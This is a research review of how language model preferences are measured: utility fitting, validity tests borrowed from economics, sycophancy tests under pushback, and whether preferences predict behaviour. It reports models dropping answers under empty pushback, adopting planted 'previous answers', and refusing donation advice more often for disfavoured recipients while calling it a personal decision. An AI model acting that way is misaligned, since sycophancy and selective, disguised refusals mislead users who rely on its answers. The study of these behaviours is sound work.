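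A deeper criticism is that one set of utilities may not describe the choices at all. Thurstone's formula treats every inconsistency as random variation around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analysed each prompt and each option order separately, so that neither could cause the inconsistencies, and still found them. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b faced moral dilemmas about whom to save, whole blocks of items departed from the overall ranking in the same way.

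The paper looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that usually prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. Thurstone's formula can violate the rule when some outcomes vary much more than others, so violations alone don't refute the formula. The blocks are better evidence against it, because purely random variation shouldn't produce them.

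A model can look indifferent when a single ranking is fitted to its choices, even if every ranking it uses is strict. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y. It picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting utilities are all equal and predict 50% for every pair.

### Tests borrowed from economics

For decades, economists have used stated-preference surveys to estimate how much households would pay for things that have no market price, such as cleaner rivers. The surveys ask people how they would vote or choose if a policy had a certain cost. Economists can't compare the answers with real prices, so they developed other standards for judging them. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, argue that these standards also suit language models.

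Some of their standards, including reliability, convergent validity and criterion validity, match those that psychologists use. A question has content validity if it describes the decision clearly and, when the respondent is a model, if the model couldn't be recalling a published survey. Answers have theoretical validity if they change when they should and in the right direction. A format is incentive compatible if it rewards truthful answers, so a set-up for models shouldn't reward telling users what they want to hear. A question is consequential if the respondent believes the answer matters. For a model, this means checking whether it behaves differently when it thinks the stakes are real.

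Theoretical validity is the most useful of these for language models because a researcher can test it without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody knows what a clean river is worth to a given household, but support for cleaning it shouldn't rise when the tax that funds the cleanup goes up.

Alexander and Kling tested this with a published survey about rivers in the central United States, which rates water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). A policy could improve every area by one level, bring all areas to Level 3 or better, or bring all areas to Level 2 or better. It could apply to the household's own watershed, to another of the same size elsewhere, or to the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the home.

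The model advised a household of four and could reason before voting yes or no. Alexander and Kling combined the nine policies with three household incomes and ten taxes, which ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year and lasted five years. Each of six models voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes.

They chose the role of adviser because an adviser who recommends paying less for a bigger improvement has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay less for it themselves may be confused or tired.

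#### Price, scope and income

The older models had the most trouble with the price test. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round of the experiment, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy improved a distant watershed, but they supported improvements to the household's own watershed at almost any price. Only the two newest models consistently turned against expensive policies. At $3,000, GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

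For the other tests, Alexander and Kling needed each model's willingness to pay, which they defined as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. They also fitted the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

where t is the tax and β is how strongly the model responds to it. The vote splits evenly at t = α/β. If α is 2 and β is 0.002, for instance, willingness to pay is $1,000, and at a tax of $2,000 only 12% of votes are yes.

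Like an exchange rate, this figure is calculated by dividing by a slope, so it becomes meaningless when the slope is close to zero. Alexander and Kling therefore give no estimate where β isn't clearly positive. Exchange-rate studies could adopt the same rule for goods whose utility hardly changes with quantity.

Scope tests check whether the amount on offer affects the answer. A policy that guarantees Level 2 everywhere delivers everything a Level 3 guarantee does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. Haiku produced the only violation, which was small enough to be chance. The distant watershed also received a lower value than the local one in all 33 scorable comparisons.

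The models made more errors when the area was enlarged. The region contains the local watershed, so improving the whole region should be worth at least as much as improving the watershed alone. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o got this wrong in five of eight comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra got all of theirs right.

Across 69 comparisons in the income test, the models' willingness to pay never fell as household income rose. Some of these comparisons were easy to pass, because the models often supported the policy even at the highest tax, $3,000, when the household earned $200,000.

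#### Plausible patterns, implausible amounts

The results changed when Alexander and Kling asked the models for a maximum tax instead of a vote. For a household with an income of $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Both models had voted for a $3,000 tax at a lower income. Letting the model reason before it named an amount multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

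The two newest models passed the tests of theoretical validity, but their dollar amounts were far higher than those from the human survey. The table gives estimates in dollars a year at an income of $75,000.

| Area | Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One level | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
| Local | At least Level 2 | 1,808 | 3,156 | 492 |
| Local | At least Level 3 | 1,220 | 1,184 | 217 |
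| Distant | One level | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| Distant | At least Level 2 | 651 | 801 | 225 |
| Distant | At least Level 3 | 485 | 541 | 95 |
| Whole region | One level | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |
| Whole region | At least Level 2 | 1,753 | 3,156 | 463 |
| Whole region | At least Level 3 | 1,058 | 1,747 | 207 |

On average, Sonnet 5's willingness-to-pay figures are about four times the human ones, and Terra's are about six times. The models' figures also rise faster with income. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, they rose 1.0% to 2.2% for each 1% of extra income, whereas human surveys usually find much less than 1%. At the 2.2% rate, a model would advise a household with slightly more than twice the income to pay about five times as much.

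A model can pass every theoretical test and still recommend a tax several times higher than people in the survey would accept. This doesn't show that the models are wrong and the people right, because the human answers were also hypothetical, and people were voting for themselves, not advising someone else. People's averages were even slightly lower for the whole region than for the local watershed, although the differences are within the margin of error.

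Alexander and Kling also always listed "No" before "Yes" in their prompt. A tendency to pick the second option, or to agree in general, could explain why some models voted yes at nearly any price. Alexander and Kling plan to run the experiment with the order reversed.

### Does a consistent ranking show what a model values?

Consistency is separate from the content of the preferences, so a model that always favours freedom over safety can be as consistent as one that always favours safety over freedom. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency as a sign of whether further training has damaged a model. Its measure is the average of |2P − 1| across pairs of 500 items, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The score is 0% if every choice is a coin toss and 100% if every choice is certain. Training a 14-billion-parameter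 Qwen model on invented documents cut its score from 65.3% to 33.4%. A high score may therefore show that a model is intact and capable without showing that it has any particular values.

A simple rule can also produce a consistent ranking. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) used the same method on GPT-5.1 with all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. He found that 99.78% of the triples he sampled were free of cycles and that the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the choices. But he had written the scenarios in sets of three, with one that follows a teaching principle, one that is neutral and one that violates it, so the model could have ranked many of them consistently just by preferring those that follow the principles.

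A model that always prefers "follows" to "neutral" and "neutral" to "violates", and chooses at random between scenarios of the same kind, would be free of cycles in about 97% of triples without having any view on which teaching principles matter most. Its rule would settle 6,912 of the 10,296 pairs, and a cycle would be possible only among three scenarios of the same kind. Such triples make up about 11% of the total, and a quarter of them would form a cycle by chance. GPT-5.1 had far fewer cycles than this model would. Even if all its cycles fell among scenarios of the same kind, only about 2% of those triples would form one, compared with 25% by chance. This rule alone therefore can't explain GPT-5.1's consistency, although a more detailed one might. Researchers can test a suspected rule by reporting results only for the pairs it leaves undecided.

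The same concern applies to the water survey. Alexander and Kling concede that a model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income, with a discount for distance. This rule ignores water quality but would still pass the scope tests, which require only that a bigger improvement be worth at least as much as a smaller one. Sonnet 5 doesn't follow the simplest version of the rule, since it values a Level 2 guarantee well above a Level 3 guarantee. A stricter test would specify in advance how much the answer should rise, or vary details that the rule ignores.

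A ranking may also reflect a convention the model learned for answering. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model play politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The method measures the preferences of whatever character the model is playing, and a chatbot's usual helpful manner may be another character. Researchers can look for preferences that persist when they change both the role and the task. Changing the task alters exchange rates and rankings within a domain, which suggests that these are less firmly part of the model than its broad priorities.

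Researchers can test how much of a measured preference comes from the question format by offering a neutral answer and by asking for the same preference in other ways, such as a rating or an amount of money. Adding a neutral option changed Mahajan and colleagues' rankings, and most of the differences Hung measured between models did not hold across formats. High accuracy on held-out pairs can't rule out an effect of the format, because those pairs use the same format as the rest.

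Defenders of utility fitting can reply that a rule may be a value. If a model always prefers the outcome that saves more lives, it hardly matters whether we call this a rule or a concern for human life. But some rules depend only on wording, and researchers can detect those by describing the same outcome in two ways, such as "ninety of 100 patients survive" and "ten of 100 patients die." A model that responds to the number of lives should give both descriptions the same utility, while one that responds to pleasant wording will rate the first much higher.

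## Does holding a position under pressure show that a model values it?

Pairwise choices can show which answer a model prefers, but not how easily a user could change that answer. Two models might both say that a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth, and one of them might drop the answer as soon as the user objects. Some researchers therefore challenge a model's first answer and ask again. They expect an answer that reflects a value to survive counterarguments, repeated questions and social pressure better than an arbitrary one.

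To test whether a model holds a position under pressure, a researcher asks it a question, records its answer, challenges that answer, and asks again. The challenge can be an argument, a bare "Are you sure?" or the news that others disagree. The share of answers that the model changes is its flip rate. Researchers often treat a high flip rate as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says.

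When a model changes its answer to a factual question under pressure, researchers can tell whether the change is an improvement. A model that switches from Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia has corrected itself, and one that switches from Canberra to Sydney has given in to the pressure. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so if a model first gives the last hospital bed to a parent of three and then to a young adult, researchers can't count the change as a correction or a mistake. They can measure only how far the answer moved, in which direction, and what pressure moved it.

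### Changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose a model answers 200 dilemmas. After reading a counterargument, it changes 60 answers, a flip rate of 30%. When the researcher asks again without an argument, it changes 40, or 20%. Only the 10-point difference can be attributed to the argument. The other changes can come from random sampling. A model that gives its usual answer 89% of the time, regardless of its earlier reply, will contradict itself in about 20% of cases (2 × 0.89 × 0.11).

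Leaving out this control can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model changes 18% of its answers after the argument and 2% when asked again without it. Its raw flip rate is lower than the first model's, but the argument accounts for 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first model.

The control matters in practice too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran each conversation twice, with and without the user's challenge but otherwise identical. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without being challenged. In an older experiment that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites, ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when a user asked whether they were sure. When Huang and Zhang tested ten recent models on moral questions, the same challenge had an average effect of less than 3 points after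 they subtracted the control. The two experiments used different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from better models and how much from subtracting the control.

### Arguments at measured distances

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied what makes a model give way. They presented 78 dilemmas on subjects such as scarce hospital beds, punishment and privacy to eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The researchers read the probability of each number directly, or estimated it from 20 samples for Claude, so they could detect a loss of confidence even when the answer stayed the same.

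In the first experiment, the prompt reminded the model of its usual answer and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. GPT-4o wrote the arguments in advance. For example, if a model usually answered 5, leaning towards the parent of three, the prompt might argue that the young adult has more years to live, to support position 1, four points away.

Nearby arguments worked much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability of giving the answer argued for rose by 39 percentage points on average at a distance of two, but by 0.2 points or less at distances of four or more. Wang and Koch fitted two straight lines to each model's results to look for the distance at which the slope changed. They found a reasonably clear threshold in five models.

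| Model | Threshold (scale points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 | 2.0 to 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 to 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 4.9 |

They conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views. But the intervals all overlap, and only two of the four newest models have a usable threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 also shows the opposite pattern at first, moving more as the distance grew and peaking at four.

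The threshold depends on counting only moves to the exact position argued for. A model that moves from 6 to 4 after an argument for 2 has closed half the gap, but this measure counts it as not moving towards the target. Wang and Koch therefore also calculated how much of the gap each model's average answer closed. For Qwen-3.7-Max, the figure was 50% at distances of up to two and 21% at four or more. A model that always moved exactly one point would produce almost the same result, closing half of a two-point gap and a fifth of a five-point gap. Qwen-3.7-Max may therefore make small concessions to any argument, however far the position is from its own. GPT-4o's drop from 31% to 7% is steeper than this rule would produce, so its resistance to distant views looks more real.

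Wang and Koch checked several other explanations for the effect of distance. Arguments for distant positions might be worse, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit without knowing the distance. Adjusting for these ratings, length and emotional tone changed the estimated effect by 3% to 19% and never reversed it. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the arguments for 20 dilemmas five times, then retested four models. The effect kept its direction in 19 of the 20 analyses.

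Rewording the dilemmas barely changed the models' rankings of them, but the models' usual answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the 16 dilemmas tested. In the rest, the baseline answer that the argument was supposed to change already depended on the wording.

The distance pattern did not carry over to facts. Wang and Koch tried 17 factual items on four models, and distance had a significant effect only on GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen-3.7-Max's answers didn't move at all. Wang and Koch suggest that models treat moral views differently from facts, but the comparison is weak because they kept only items that all four models answered correctly with fair confidence. If an argument can't move an answer, its distance can't make a difference. A fairer comparison would use facts the models are as unsure about as the dilemmas.

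### Planted positions

In the second experiment, Wang and Koch told a model that it, the user or another AI had previously given an answer that differed from the model's usual one. They did not argue for that answer, and they counted the attempt as a success if the model became more likely to give it than its usual one.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | "The user's previous answer" | "Another AI assistant's previous answer" |
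|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The word "your" accounted for much of the difference. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 81% of the time with the full wording and 13% of the time without "your". A different instruction, to consider a given position and evaluate it carefully, had a larger effect on the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the position 85% of the time, although the instruction gave no reason to do so. It may have understood the instruction as a request for that answer, in which case the flip shows that it followed an instruction and is little evidence about its values.

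Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer, while repeating the false claim about the planted one. Of the planted answers they had adopted, seven of the eight models kept 26% to 47%, and the eighth, Qwen 2.5, kept 86%. This is a problem for the whole approach, under which keeping an answer after a counterargument counts as the mark of a value, because the planted answers were arbitrary and the models still kept many of them.

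### Agreement and opposition from peers

In the third experiment, three copies of the same model played peers who argued for assigned positions, and the tested model then answered again. This experiment did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often the probability of a model's first answer ended up below 50%.

| Peers for and against | Five more capable models | Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 |
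|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| 0 for, 3 against | 41.5% | 91.5% |

The two weaker models gave way a little more with each additional opponent. The others held out against a majority as long as they had one ally, much as people do in classic conformity experiments. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max were more confident with one ally and two opponents than with three allies. Capability does not fully explain which models held out, because GPT-5.4 gave way to unanimous opposition in 60% of trials and GPT-5.4-mini in only 14%.

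The top row also shows why a control is necessary. The more capable models abandoned their first answer in 14.5% of trials even when every peer supported it, so unanimous opposition raised the rate by 27 percentage points, to 41.5%. But full support isn't a neutral control, because some supporters argued for a stronger version of the model's view. A model that moved from 5 to 7 to join them would count as having abandoned its answer.

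### Wrong answers with good arguments

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to separate the content of an argument from the pressure of a disagreeing user. For 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they had a model write an argument for a wrong option in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new conversation, they showed this argument to a model that had answered the question correctly, added a short remark that the reasoning supported another choice, and asked it to answer again.

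The share of correct answers that models changed ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5 35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. The length of the argument made little difference on average. Presenting the argument as the model's own made every model change its answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for the smallest Qwen model. The text of the argument was the same in both conditions, so its quality can't explain the increase. This supports Wang and Koch's finding that models give extra weight to statements that appear to be their own earlier ones.

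The researchers also had models challenge one another with ten-sentence arguments. Differences between the models receiving the arguments explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while differences between the models writing them explained 12.0%. When the researchers picked the most effective argument for each question, the flip rate of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, although GPT-5.1's barely changed. A model may therefore hold its position only because the challenges were weak.

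These flip rates are not corrected for answers that would have changed without the arguments. The models ran without random sampling, which should keep such changes rare, but asking a question twice can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. All the arguments favoured wrong options, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether good arguments correct wrong answers.

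### The same model can look firm or weak

Huang and Zhang separated the parts of a pressure test more fully than the other studies did. They used 240 short first-person accounts, such as one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria, and asked models whether the action was wrong or acceptable. Some of their challenges stated the opposite opinion, and others only disputed the answer. The table shows the increase in flips over the control, in percentage points, for the two models that each kind of challenge affected most.

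| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict | User says the answer isn't right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How ten models ranked when given an opposing opinion was unrelated to how they ranked when their answers were disputed, with an average correlation of −0.01. Changing how confidently the opinion was stated, or how forcefully the answer was disputed, affected the ranking much less. A benchmark that used only one kind of challenge would therefore give a precise ranking that a benchmark using the other kind would not reproduce. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its answers when given the opposing opinion, even on accounts where its own answers were divided.

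The format of the model's second answer also matters. These results come from free replies that end in a verdict. When Huang and Zhang asked for "yes" or "no" instead, the effect of the dispute on Haiku 4.5 fell from 21.7 points to 4.2, and the correlation between the two kinds of challenge rose to 0.65. Part of the reason is that pressure made models more likely to say "no" both when asked whether the action was wrong and when asked whether it was acceptable, even though those answers are opposite verdicts. When the researchers counted only the question on which a changed verdict required a "yes", the correlation was 0.34.

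A flip can also be a return to the model's usual view. The researchers first collected 21 answers to each account, then replayed some conversations with an answer the model gave only occasionally. In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion moved these answers back towards the usual one by 32.5 to 76.8 points more than the control, and other challenges had a similar effect. A test that happens to start from an unusual answer will count this return to the usual view as weakness.

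Models were less likely to change longer answers when nobody challenged them. Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, either alone or with reasons. When the verdict was one the model rarely gave, the model changed it 53% as often as it would have if it had ignored its earlier answer, and 40% as often when reasons were included. But when the verdict was the model's usual one and a user stated the opposite opinion, reasons reduced the effect of the pressure by only 3.1 points on average. A statement that the verdict had been carefully considered, with no argument for it, gave much of the same protection. A model may stick to an answer partly because the conversation already contains a paragraph defending it.

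### Is one value firmer than another?

Most pressure tests compare different models, but a researcher interested in values also wants to know whether a single model defends honesty more firmly than, say, privacy. Some studies partly address this. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) found that models that read both images and text changed their judgments about society more often under pressure than their judgments about personal or interpersonal matters. It suggests that societal judgments depend on abstract ideas such as justice and liberty, whereas the others usually involve visible harm. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' tests, models changed 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes and 20.9% on elementary mathematics. Those moral questions have official answers, so this difference shows how contested the subject is more than which values a model holds.

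*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) looked at which values models adopted from one another. Claude and Gemini models often adopted appeals to personal liberty from GPT, while GPT most often adopted empathy and understanding. A value that spreads in debate may be persuasive, but its spread doesn't show that the model that introduced it would defend it under pressure.

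Comparing values is difficult because some dilemmas are closer calls than others. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger where a model's own answers were divided than where all 21 agreed. Suppose pressure changes 5% of a model's clear answers and 50% of its close ones, for any value. If 10% of the honesty dilemmas and 40% of the privacy dilemmas are close, the model will change 9.5% of its honesty answers and 23% of its privacy answers. It will seem to hold honesty much more firmly, although it responds to pressure the same way on both. Researchers would have to match the dilemmas on how consistent the baseline answers are, and match the arguments on strength, before comparing the two values.

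### Firm values, stubbornness and good reasons to change

Supporters of pressure tests can point out that we judge people in a similar way, trusting someone's claim to value honesty more if they stay honest when it becomes awkward. Challenging a model's answer in many different ways also shows whether the answer is stable, which no single questionnaire item could show.

A model can hold its position under pressure for reasons unrelated to the value. It may resist changing any answer, its training may have taught it a standard reply to pushback, or it may fail to process the argument. A model can also reasonably change its answer while keeping the same value. For example, a model that values patients' lives might oppose a risky treatment, then support it after learning that the alternative is worse. Tests should therefore separate arguments that add facts from arguments that only favor a different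 priority.

Irrelevant challenges help separate these cases. In the hospital dilemma, for example, the user might object that the building dates from 1974. The invented figures below show how much more often answers flip after a challenge than when the question is simply asked again.

| Relevant argument | Irrelevant argument | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 2 points | The model responds to reasons |
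| 25 points | 24 points | The model gives way to any challenge |
| 1 point | 1 point | A firm value, stubbornness, a trained reply or an unread argument |

Real models can resemble the middle row. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used factual questions to compare the effects of a user's stated opinion and of pushback with no content. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave in to the empty pushback 38.6% of the time and to the opinion 32.8% of the time. A Mistral model gave in to the empty pushback 10.7% of the time, its lowest rate in any condition.

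Further checks can narrow down the bottom row. Asking the model to summarise the argument shows whether the model processed it. Planting the opposite answer as the model's own shows whether it defends anything it appears to have said. Giving it evidence of the right answer to a factual question it got wrong shows whether it ever changes its mind. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged, and an opposing opinion had a 51-point larger effect on its wrong answers than on its correct ones. For Haiku 4.5, the effect was 16.5 points smaller on wrong answers, and most of its flips came without any visible recalculation. The two models' raw flip rates would not show this difference.

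Tests that use moral questions need arguments in both directions, because these questions have no correct answer for the model to move towards. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) collected 972,000 responses from nine models after helpful and harmful nudges. On factual questions, models followed helpful nudges more than harmful ones, scoring 1.58, where 1 means no difference. On moral questions they scored 1.04, and more capable models did no better. The study had to treat one answer to each moral question as the better one, which suits clear cases more than real dilemmas.

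A model that rarely contradicts itself can still give verdicts that depend on who is speaking. After *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own moral arguments, swapping the options reversed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. Another test presented the same conflict from each party's point of view. The model sided with whichever party was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, barely changed from 45.3% before training.

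A model's response to pressure would be stronger evidence that it holds a value if arguments moved it further towards that value than away from it. Suppose a model is evenly split on a set of dilemmas between honesty and kindness. Equally good arguments move it 30 points towards honesty but only 5 towards kindness, and irrelevant arguments don't move it in either direction. This model changes its answers often, so it would count as weakly committed if judged by its flip rate, but the pattern of its changes suggests that it gives more weight to arguments for honesty.

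## Do measured preferences predict what a model does?

A model can defend honesty against every objection in a test and still write a misleading sales letter when nobody has mentioned honesty. Researchers can look for such failures with a behavioural consistency check. They measure a preference, predict how a model with that preference would act in a separate task where the preference is not the topic, and test the prediction. For instance, if a model says it would rather save pandas than cockroaches, they might predict that it will work harder to raise money for pandas than for cockroaches.

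Researchers mean different things by what a model "does", and some of these are much better evidence than others. The weakest evidence comes from asking the model to pick between descriptions of actions, which is close to giving it a detailed questionnaire item. Text that a model writes for a user, such as advice or an essay, is better evidence because the text is itself the behaviour. The best evidence comes from environments with tools, where a model can transfer money or edit files and a log records each step.

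### Choosing between described actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares seven models' stated positions on 56 of Schwartz's values with the actions they choose. Its framework, ValueActionLens, places each value in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, by combining 12 countries with 11 topics. For each value and setting, a language model writes one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The tested model reports how far it agrees with the value in that setting and, in a separate prompt, chooses between the two actions. The researchers average the answers over eight wordings of each task and reduce them to "agree" or "disagree".

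The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. In one conflict, a model rejected social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team and enforce the deadlines. A competent manager could do the same, so the conflict may come from how the action was labeled.

Shen and colleagues' main score, F1, shows a larger gap between models than their mismatch rates do. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.18, although their mismatch rates were 15.5% and 19.2%. F1 excludes cases where a model both endorses a value and acts on it, which are the majority. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo said it disagreed with a value in about 1,540 cases but picked the opposing action in only about 190. Its score is low because it almost always chose the action that expresses the value. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and estimate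 that random answers would score about 0.3.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, matched words to deeds more closely by pairing each test question about words with one about deeds. The pairs compare opinions, ethical values and non-ethical values with actions, and theories with their application. Models often endorsed a position but chose actions that contradicted it. But the deeds are still answers to test questions, so a mismatch could mean that a model answers the two kinds of question differently. It doesn't show which answer the model would follow in real work.

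### Short choices and long answers

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang measured value preferences in written text as well as in choices between described actions. They tested five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after alignment training. The models first picked an action in each of the DailyDilemmas, and a rating system designed for team games divided the credit among the values behind each action. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting, as instructed, with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. A value scores 0.2 if it first appears in the second of ten arguments and 0.8 if it first appears in the eighth, and a low average across dilemmas counts as a strong preference.

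The rankings from short choices and long answers correlated only weakly at every length, though alignment training improved the match modestly. Long answers of different lengths also agreed poorly with one another, especially those with five arguments. A ranking that changes when the model writes ten arguments instead of five can't agree closely with any other ranking, so the weak correlation may come as much from an unreliable measure of long answers as from a difference between choosing and writing. The long answers are also partly self-reports, because the model was told to put its preferred values first, which amounts to ranking them.

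### Do models write better for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' pairwise choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted held-out choices well. In the second half of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they started from those utilities and did not ask the models about values.

Each model then wrote an essay for a competition. The prompt said that if the essay won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. The two versions were otherwise identical, and both told the model not to mention the prize. The models also wrote grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair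 of texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and they could declare a tie.

The panel tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs. In the remaining 3,865, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, averaged over models, tasks and domains. This is indistinguishable from chance, since the 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the preferred outcome.

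This result could have arisen because the models were already writing as well as they could, or because the judges could not recognise a better text. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran a second comparison. They promised the same good outcome in both prompts, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but in one they also urged the model to use the "maximum care and effort". The texts written with this added request won 76.8% of the decided comparisons, with a clear advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. Even the top of the interval for preferred outcomes is only 3.6 percentage points above an even split, about a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort.

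| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as winning | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

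The plea can't rule out that the models ignored the sentence about the prize, but the last row of the table addresses that possibility. When the prize was something like bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, models wrote worse than when the prompt named no prize, even after the researchers removed refusals. The models must therefore have taken the prize into account, at least when it was extreme.

Allowing the models to reason before writing essays did not change the result. The win rate also did not rise steadily with the gap between the two utilities, although it reached 57.3% in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. In the LessWrong post *Do LLMs Have Desires*, Ackerman reports that this exception came entirely from the policy domain. The cause seems to be that the models wrote worse essays for policies they ranked low, since they did not write better ones for policies they ranked high.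 The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards, in one subset, but it suggests that aversion could affect a model's work even if attraction does not.

### Advice, refusals and supposedly random picks

Preferences seem to have much more influence when the model gives advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 possible recipients of donations. The models chose between pairs of recipients and also ranked 36 of them in full. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

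In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt included an instruction to act on these preferences, but the user did acknowledge that the choice between two recipients was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to act on them.

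The correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. Pairwise preferences matched pairwise advice slightly better than they matched the models' own direct rankings. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" may draw on the same judgment about which recipient does more good. The correlation still matters to a user who wants impartial advice, but predicting a model's advice from its answers to such similar questions is fairly easy.

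Measured preferences also predicted how often models refused. Slama and colleagues repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons they gave for refusing also changed. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals about the most preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred quarter. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model refused more often for some recipients than for others.

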